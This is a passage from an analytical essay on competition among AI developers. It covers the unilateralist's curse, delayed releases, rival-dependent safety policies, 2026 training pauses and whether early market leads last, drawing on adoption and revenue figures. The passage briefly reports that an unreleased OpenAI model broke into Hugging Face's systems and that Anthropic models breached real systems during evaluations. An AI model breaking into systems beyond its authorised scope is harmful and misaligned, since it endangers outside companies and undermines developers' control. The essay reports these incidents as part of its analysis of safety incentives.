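Suppose also that every developer would release the model if it thought the risk was below 6%. A single developer has a 16% chance of mistakenly releasing it. The chance that at least one developer does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for a single developer and N is the number of developers. This gives 58% for five developers and 82% for ten. Self-interest increases the chance of a release. If it lowers every developer's estimate by two percentage points, the chance for five developers rises from 58% to 84%.

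An agent can correct for the curse by requiring a more favourable estimate before it acts, because being about to act when others have not suggests that it may be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case in which the action's true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for at least 1.

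Correcting in this way protects bidders in an auction from overpaying, but it doesn't protect a developer in a race. If the developer waits for stronger evidence and its rival doesn't, the rival gets the benefits of being first and the public still faces the danger. The correction works for Bostrom and colleagues' agents because they all share the same goal.

They also consider solutions that rely less on each agent's judgement, such as sharing evidence, holding a vote or deferring to existing law. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. One party can spoil any agreement that needs everyone's participation, so a single developer that saw little danger could undo an industry-wide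 pause in AI development.

The main objection is that many past advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved matters had everyone followed it in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone did some good. The objection is also weaker where a mistake is irreversible. Societies can tolerate mavericks when they can abandon the bad ideas and keep the good ones, but they cannot do this after a catastrophe.

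### What the example assumes

The figures of 5.3% and 3.8% depend above all on the assumption that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar methods, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If half the variance in their estimates came from a shared error, the lowest of five would average 6.7% instead of 5.3%. The least worried developer would then be less of an outlier, but the whole industry could be too optimistic at once. Comparing estimates would not alert developers to the shared error, because their estimates would agree.

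The example also assumes that every developer can release whenever it likes, but a company can release only what it has built. If the most worried developer is a year ahead of the others, it will reach the market first unless it waits a full year, so differences in skill and money can easily hide differences in caution.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of the action is the same whoever takes it, which is doubtful for AI models. A developer that has spent heavily on safety may estimate a lower risk for its own model because the model really is safer. The lowest estimate could then come from the most careful developer, whose early release would be no cause for alarm. Someone who saw only the estimate and the release date could not distinguish this developer from a reckless one.

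### The chatbots of 2022

Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it and chose to continue internal testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Claude launched in March 2023, according to NDTV.

Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he gave much the same reason on an investor's podcast that year and called the choice "very commercially expensive". Perrigo estimates that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

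These accounts are first-hand, but they come from a chief executive whose company benefits from being known for restraint. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as evidence that Anthropic put safety above money. The delay did happen, and giving up such an opportunity is a more credible signal than a promise, but the motive is harder to verify. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to serve millions of users. Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei could see only later how much Anthropic had given up by waiting.

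Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but had not opened to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. This is weaker evidence for premise 2 because Google's search business depends on people trusting its answers, which gave it a commercial reason to hold back a chatbot that makes things up, whether or not it feared a catastrophe.

The order of events fits the premise, since at least one developer that said it was more worried had a product ready and let a rival go first. But it is less clear that OpenAI was the least worried. Perrigo writes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given warnings similar to Amodei's. OpenAI may have thought that this chatbot was harmless, or that public use was the best way to learn about its dangers. Also, among three companies, the least worried would go first a third of the time by chance.

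But within two years of holding back, a developer known for caution had reached the front. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as, by some measures, the most capable AI system then available to the public. Amodei said this was because learning what the dangers are requires building and studying powerful systems. Critics told Perrigo that building them adds to the competitive pressure, whatever the builder's intentions.

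The 2022 delay also did little to prevent a race. Amodei compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. His restraint allowed some months of testing for one model, but OpenAI could still decide alone when the public would first get a capable chatbot.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have since made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. It allows OpenAI to lower those requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the danger would then already exist, so OpenAI's safeguards could prevent less of it.

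To lower its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI announced the clause as a response to shifts in the industry, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it.

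Suppose three developers all adopt such a clause, and their safeguards are scored out of ten. Two of them score 9 and 8, and the third releases a model with a score of 3. The clause stops the others from going below 3, so it rules out the endless undercutting in *Racing to the Precipice*. But it lets both of them fall to just above 3, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk could prevent this, but each company judges that condition for itself and might honestly conclude that its own reduction adds little to a danger that others have already created.

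Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions when nobody invokes the clause. Under the framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, must consider the "baseline risk" from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge adjustments made under the clause, but the framework does not repeat that requirement for these routine judgements.

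Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started out stricter, with a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top", and Perrigo notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned Perrigo that such voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive.

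Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has no longer included the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would not now pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause at least requires a rival to have released something dangerous first, whereas Anthropic's change makes a pause depend on its own position in the race. One defence of the change is that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while others continue, and Gan's figures on unilateral restraint give that argument some support. But the change also means that the company most closely associated with caution has accepted in its own rules that competition can outweigh a safety concern.

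### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following months OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times. In early August it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, its next model. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

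On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused work and held back the model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

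OpenAI's response to the breach shows some evidence of real caution. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that work would remain stopped for as long as it took to meet the requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, 2026). The new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), which a company that cared only about speed would not accept voluntarily.

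OpenAI had also committed in advance, in its 2025 framework, to halt development of any model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level. The August pause suggests that a developer can keep a written promise despite commercial pressure, at least in part. But OpenAI stopped only some of the work on Astra, decided for itself what was adequate, and was rewriting the framework at the time. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It gave Astra that rating in *Path to Astra*, two weeks after confirming that the rewrite was still under way.

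Fear of legal trouble could have led to much the same behaviour. A developer whose AI breaks into another company's computers may face lawsuits and official investigations, and a second incident would look worse than the first. Governments have also begun to make rules about developers' safety practices. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in company policies, OpenAI has a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. A company is unlikely to announce that its lawyers asked for a pause, so we can't tell from OpenAI's public explanations how much fear of legal trouble mattered.

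Anthropic's slowdown is easier to separate from a particular accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the decision was not a response to any incident (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

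Amodei's account deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. According to Axios, Anthropic had disclosed during the summer that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The delay cost Anthropic no immediate revenue because its current products stayed on sale. It came in the same month as the company's stock market listing, and Amodei announced it in an essay that called for laws to control the pace of every developer.

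The delay was not trivial, however. Mathur relays Amodei's point that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half the gap. Such a delay reduces a leader's advantage or puts a trailing company further behind. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a developer with a larger lead will take more care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* makes a similar point about races with no finishing line, where a large gap gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this, but a sincerely worried company in second place might have done the same.

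What rivals do during a pause affects how much it hurts the developer and how much it achieves. OpenAI says that its own stoppage hurt it competitively and that it acted without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that uncertainty makes joint restraint difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company also had to prepare for the same kind of development happening elsewhere. Anthropic announced its delay about ten weeks after OpenAI's September stoppage began, and presented it as its own decision. By then OpenAI had resumed selling high-risk systems. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model with a Critical cybersecurity rating, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI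 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

These events count against a crude version of premise 2, in which only careless companies become leading developers. They don't show that the more worried developers release first as often as the less worried ones, and the pauses lasted weeks in an industry where leads last months. The premise also overlooks risks before release. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that is slow to deploy can still endanger outsiders during training and testing, so its release dates are an incomplete measure of its caution.

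### What caution earns

The pauses make more sense in a competitive industry if care has benefits as well as costs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three researchers then at OpenAI, describes several incentives for care. Customers may pay more for safer products and avoid companies with a bad reputation. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does, and regulators can fine it or restrict its business. Employees and managers also care about the effects of their work for reasons other than profit.

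Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". That would explain Anthropic's later wealth, but so would a customer preference for more capable models, since Claude was often among the most capable. Sales figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Business customers probably give developers the most direct reason to be careful. Unlike most individual users, they can test a model before buying it, write requirements into a contract and move their spending if something goes wrong. But the market rewards reliability more than it reduces the hazard externality. A bank, for example, mostly wants a model that gives correct answers and keeps its data private. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a future model that could help someone build a biological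 weapon, because most of that harm would fall on people who are not customers of the bank or the developer.

Restricted access may be an exception. In the unilateralist's curse, release is a single yes-or-no decision, but a developer can also be cautious by limiting who gets a model instead of withholding it completely. OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Security professionals have good reason to want such a tool, and selling it only to those who pass vetting limits misuse while still producing revenue.

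Reputation matters to developers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, the company thought it worth contesting the impression that it had become less careful. But concern for reputation can lead to better safeguards or to better public relations, and outsiders struggle to tell which. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares the problem to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot assess. Passengers can rely on regulators with long experience of aircraft, but buyers of AI have far less to rely on.

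Liability can deter a developer from accidents it could afford to pay for, such as a break-in at another company, but no court can collect more than the developer and its insurers have. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage has no financial reason to worry about the other $9 trillion.

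## How long an early lead lasts

Any developer that reaches a new market first has the customers to itself for a while. Premise 3 also requires that the users and revenue stay once rivals arrive, and that they stay because the developer was early.

### First, large or simply better

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery (1988) define a first-mover advantage as a pioneer's ability to earn economic profits, meaning profits above what its investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. They name three sources of these profits: staying ahead in technology, securing scarce assets before others want them, and having customers who would find it costly to leave. Being first also has drawbacks, since later firms can copy what the pioneer paid to discover and wait to see what customers want.

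Other advantages often come with an early start but don't depend on it. A network effect favours the product with the most users, so a late entrant that overtakes the pioneer gains the benefit. Economies of scale favour the firm that sells the most, because it spreads its fixed costs over more customers. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million. Switching costs help a supplier keep its existing customers, whenever it entered the market, but don't help it attract new ones.

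These advantages have different effects once a rival offers an equally good model at the same price. If the developer's only advantage was a better model, its customers no longer have a reason to prefer it. If switching takes a lot of money or effort, existing customers stay, but new ones could choose either supplier. With a strong network effect, even new customers choose the product with more users.

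Early research found that pioneers tended to keep large market shares for a long time. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that much of this research left out firms that had failed and relied on survivors' own accounts. A successful latecomer may describe itself as the pioneer. Pampers, for example, was a latecomer, since Chux had sold disposable nappies decades earlier.

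Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10%. Companies that led their markets during the early growth phase had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but only 8% of them failed and their average share was 28%.

The public had been able to use other chatbots for years before ChatGPT, so people who call OpenAI the first mover because ChatGPT succeeded are making the same mistake. In Golder and Tellis's terms, OpenAI looks more like an early leader than a pioneer, which would be a good sign for it. But ChatGPT is only four years old, and Golder and Tellis studied markets over decades.

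### How an AI developer might keep its lead

Network effects are the weakest reason to expect an early lead to last. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot works just as well if nobody else uses it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. They add that knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first "reasoning" model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors could see from its success that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

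User data might have an effect similar to a network's, because more users give a developer more material for improving its models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) points out that every provider collects conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction that competitors cannot buy. This advantage depends mostly on size, so a late entrant with many users also collects plenty of data. Google, for example, had its web index and YouTube long before it had a chatbot.

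Competitors may also get some of the benefit through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Taboga notes that the claims are contested and doubts that copying works well for long tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. The copy's training data also contains few examples of recovering from such mistakes, because the original seldom made them. Taboga considers it an open question how long a data advantage can last.

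Companies that build products on one developer's model may find it hard to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice over two periods. In the first, a company adapts an established developer's model for its own application, and in the second it can switch to a new entrant's. The more the company uses the first model, the more it learns about that model's strengths and failures, and the cheaper further adaptation becomes.

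The established developer's response depends on how strong this learning is. If the learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. If it is very strong, the developer charges a low fee at first, because heavy use now will hold the customer later. If it is moderate, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less about its model, since some of that information would also help the customer adapt a rival's model. Customers are harder to keep when their experience carries over to other models, so how long a lead lasts depends partly on whether they are learning to use one particular model or AI models in general.

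Stored memory and connections to other software create more ordinary switching costs. Taboga lists chat histories, personalisation, access permissions for coding tools and tests designed around one model's behaviour. An office that has connected a coding assistant to its software, approved its permissions and trained its staff would have to repeat some of that work to change suppliers. As with products built on one model, the advantage comes from being first with a particular customer, so a late entrant can still gain it with customers who have not bought yet.

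Contracts for computing power are the closest equivalent in AI to the scarce assets Lieberman and Montgomery describe. Anthropic has signed about $450 billion of non-cancellable cloud agreements covering the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The New York Times puts the total at $807 billion when conditional agreements are included, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A lack of computing power can limit a developer even when it has a good model. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.

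Signing early helps, but a latecomer with enough money can also sign. The contracts carry a risk as well, because Anthropic must book capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use. Nor is computing power enough by itself. SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk's SpaceX absorbed, is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power, yet its Grok models received only 2.2% of businesses' AI token spending in Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill usage.)

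The most powerful mechanism for extending a lead would be AI that speeds up AI research. A developer with the best internal model could use it to build the next one sooner, and so on. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), discuss the danger that the market will "tip" toward a dominant supplier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this kind of self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company is presenting this plan to investors who are deciding whether to fund it.

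Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity eventually limiting progress. How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how capability grows. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays 41% ahead indefinitely. If capability instead rises by one unit a year from zero, the leader is twice as far along after one year but only about 5% ahead after ten.

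This mechanism also fits premise 3 poorly, because a developer can use a model for its own research without releasing it. The benefit comes from having the most capable model, which a company could have without selling anything.

### A falling share without a lost customer

A pioneer's market share, the obvious measure of its lead, can fall sharply even if it keeps every customer. Suppose businesses spend $100 million a year on AI models, of which the pioneer receives $90 million. A year later, total spending has tripled to $300 million. Of the $200 million increase, $140 million goes to a later entrant and $60 million to the pioneer. The pioneer's revenue has risen by two-thirds, to $150 million, but its share has dropped from 90% to 50%.

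Even enormous switching costs would not prevent the drop in this market, since they protect only the original $90 million. They would matter more once growth slowed and most spending came from customers who had already chosen a supplier.

The example resembles what has happened among businesses. Anthropic at one point received more than 73% of the money spent by first-time AI buyers, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, which cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. OpenAI, the pioneer, has done much better among consumers.

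### ChatGPT's consumers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users after five days and 100 million monthly users after two months, according to Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*. They studied worldwide data on seven AI assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025. Over that period, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

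These figures imply that ChatGPT took about three-quarters of the growth in daily users, though people who used two apps count twice. So its share fell much less than the pioneer's in the example. At the end of 2025, Gemini had about 12.5% of the market and Claude about 0.5%.

ChatGPT's users also returned more often. On an average day in December 2025, 43.5% of its monthly users opened the app, compared with 17% for Gemini and 19.5% for Claude. Google can promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, but most of the people it reached that way evidently did not start using Gemini daily. ChatGPT's higher figure could be due to habit and brand, or to a better product. Cohen and colleagues credit ChatGPT's first-mover brand, but they have no comparison with a market where an equally good assistant arrived first.

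Their data also leave out use through web browsers and other Google products, so they probably understate Gemini's reach. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that Google had taken consumer market share from OpenAI, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and revenue. But OpenAI's user numbers have kept growing. By late 2026 the company claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). That figure covers more than mobile apps and counts users by the week, so it does not extend the earlier series.

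Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's mobile users never pay, and that the app earns about $9 a year per daily user, compared with about $28 for Claude. Claude had roughly one twenty-fifth of Gemini's users but produced 61% more mobile revenue. OpenAI's early lead has given it a large and loyal audience, which it can try to turn into revenue through subscriptions and advertising.

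### How Anthropic passed OpenAI among businesses

Ramp publishes a monthly index of the share of its US business customers that pay each AI developer. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
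|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as first published | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| October 2025, as later reported | 16.6% | 40.6% |
| April 2026, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The table combines several editions of the index, so its figures do not form a continuous series. The first October 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the later ones from Freedom Bunker's account of the index. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* gives OpenAI 39.5% in June after a fall of 0.1 points. Its May figure was therefore 39.6%, over seven points above the April figure in the table, so Ramp probably revised its method or its sample in between. Within a single edition, which is a safer comparison, OpenAI stayed at 40.6% in the year to October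 2026, while Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that the index counts how many companies pay a developer but doesn't measure how much they spend or use. The index also covers only companies that use Ramp. In response to the April figures, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's large corporate deals are not ones "where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp also counts invoices, which weakens the objection, but a large corporation may pay OpenAI through a system that Ramp doesn't track.

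Anthropic's own accounts suggest that its growth extends well beyond Ramp's customers. Over half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The number of customers bringing in at least that much rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in a year. OpenAI may also have grown quickly among large corporations, so these numbers do not show which company leads in that market.

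Most of the change came from companies adding Anthropic rather than dropping OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the businesses in the index paid any supplier for AI in October 2026. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both. An earlier edition, Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% the year before. He suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that companies might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If they are still deciding, the present shares are weak evidence of which supplier will keep these customers.

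Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, has called the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools minimal. Ramp has an interest in that view because it sells a service that sends each request to the cheapest suitable model. Other evidence supports his view, however. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts as "not particularly restrictive", citing accounts from companies that had signed or seen them. The biggest customers should be able to bargain hard, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue from Ramp's customers.

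Anthropic's filing reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which suggests customer loyalty. Customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then, counting those who left as spending nothing. But the rate can be this high even if many customers leave. If ten customers spend $10 each, five leave and the other five raise their spending to $180 each, the rate is still 900%. Rapid growth in AI use could produce such a figure whether switching costs are high or low.

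A third developer, SpaceXAI, may now be repeating Anthropic's rise. The share of Ramp businesses paying SpaceXAI reached 6.3% in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian compares its strategy to Anthropic's strategy of offering a strong coding tool first and then a popular product for less technical users. He expects the competition to push prices down.

### Revenue and profit

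Developers often describe their revenue as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $2 billion in one month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned far less in the months before. Companies choose when to announce these figures, and the press reports others from unnamed sources.

Anthropic had aimed for a run rate of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and reached it about eight months early, according to Axios. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, gives more reliable figures. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion and notes that the filing left the space for a run rate blank. Bloomberg put third-quarter revenue at $16.8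 billion, as relayed by thezvi. Multiplying the second- and third-quarter figures by four gives run rates of about $46 billion and $67 billion.

OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to the Financial Times figures in Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it will almost certainly exceed OpenAI's forecast for the year. But OpenAI says that its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45%. Run rate and quarterly revenue are different measures, but the figures suggest that Anthropic's lead may be no more secure than OpenAI's was.

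Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made much profit. In its latest quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. Lieberman and Montgomery define first-mover advantage by profit, so by their definition OpenAI's early start has not yet given it an advantage. Investors have covered the losses because they expect profits later.

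Some evidence suggests that larger scale lowers costs. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Economies of scale would produce this pattern, since training a model costs the same however many people use it. Higher prices or more efficient models could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, Anthropic achieved this improvement despite entering the market after OpenAI.

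### Loyal users and cheap models

Market shares and company accounts do not show how long individual users stay. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers and other users can choose among hundreds of models. The researchers, who worked for OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, grouped each model's users by the month they first used it, then checked how many were still active in later months.

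Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to each model being the first to do some valuable task well enough. Users with that task built their systems around the model and then had little reason to switch. No group stayed long with models that arrived without such a breakthrough, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

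On this account, being first to solve a customer's problem matters more than being first to market, and every new capability gives developers another chance. But the study cannot rule out that people who try a model in its first month simply differ from later users. They may be more committed to AI or have larger projects. The charts also track individual models, so someone who moves to the same developer's next model probably counts as lost, which would understate loyalty to the developer.

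Models that are almost as good and much cheaper are a harder test of users' loyalty. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The open models achieved around 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models handled roughly 80% of the tokens. Some customers did switch, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

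Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Aubakirova and colleagues had suggested in late 2025 that open models were settling at around 30% of usage, but that did not last. The four companies' volume still nearly tripled in those six months. As in the example of the pioneer, most of their loss of share came from growth elsewhere.

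Token share also overstates the loss of revenue. If 2025 prices still applied and all the other traffic went to open models, the four companies' 23% of tokens would bring in about 71% of the revenue. And OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its users are probably among the least loyal customers in the market.

Ordinary businesses have moved much less. In June 2026 only 5.8% of the AI-spending businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer many models, which Ramp treats as a rough measure of interest in open and Chinese models. Of those, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee a month, compared with about $11 for AI-spending businesses in general. These companies seem to have added cheap models while keeping the expensive ones.

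Aubakirova and colleagues also find that, across the models on OpenRouter, a price 10% lower corresponds to only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. They conclude that leading developers can charge more for important work. However, the comparison is between different models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so it does not show how many customers a developer would lose if an equally good rival charged less.

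Stock prices offer some evidence about which companies such a rival threatens most. In the days around the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model near the frontier, shares in the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%. Other news affected markets in the same days, so the release may not have caused all of the difference. Taboga concludes that a company is better protected if it also controls distribution, computing infrastructure or customer relationships. But this protection mostly comes from being large and diversified, which Alibaba and Tencent already were before they sold AI models.

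### Where premise 3 holds

So far, most customers have stayed with the early entrants. ChatGPT remains dominant among consumers, OpenAI's share of paying businesses was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier, and its revenue is still growing. An early release can bring a developer a large income that continues after strong competitors arrive.

There is much less evidence that the income lasts because the developer was early. OpenAI has also had some of the best models and has spent enormous sums improving them. If it had stopped improving them in 2023, its early start would probably be worth little by now. Most of the past year's growth among business customers went to Anthropic, which held back the first Claude in 2022 and still became at least as rich as OpenAI.

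A developer needs money to gain political influence, but it can have that money without a market position that is safe from rivals, or even a profit. OpenAI has the money, but so does Anthropic, which should have fallen behind if the premise were correct.

Developers may still rush even when leads are short-lived. If Aubakirova and colleagues are right, each new capability gives developers a brief chance to win customers who will then stay. A developer that misses one chance can try again with its next model, so it has less to gain from any single release than in a winner-take-all race, but it has a new reason to hurry every few months.

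## Where the political money comes from

Under Premise 4, developers turn revenue into influence over rules. Companies bring money into politics by paying lobbyists and trade associations, and some give to political groups. Founders and investors also give their own money, and all of them can fund research and advocacy.

### Federal lobbying

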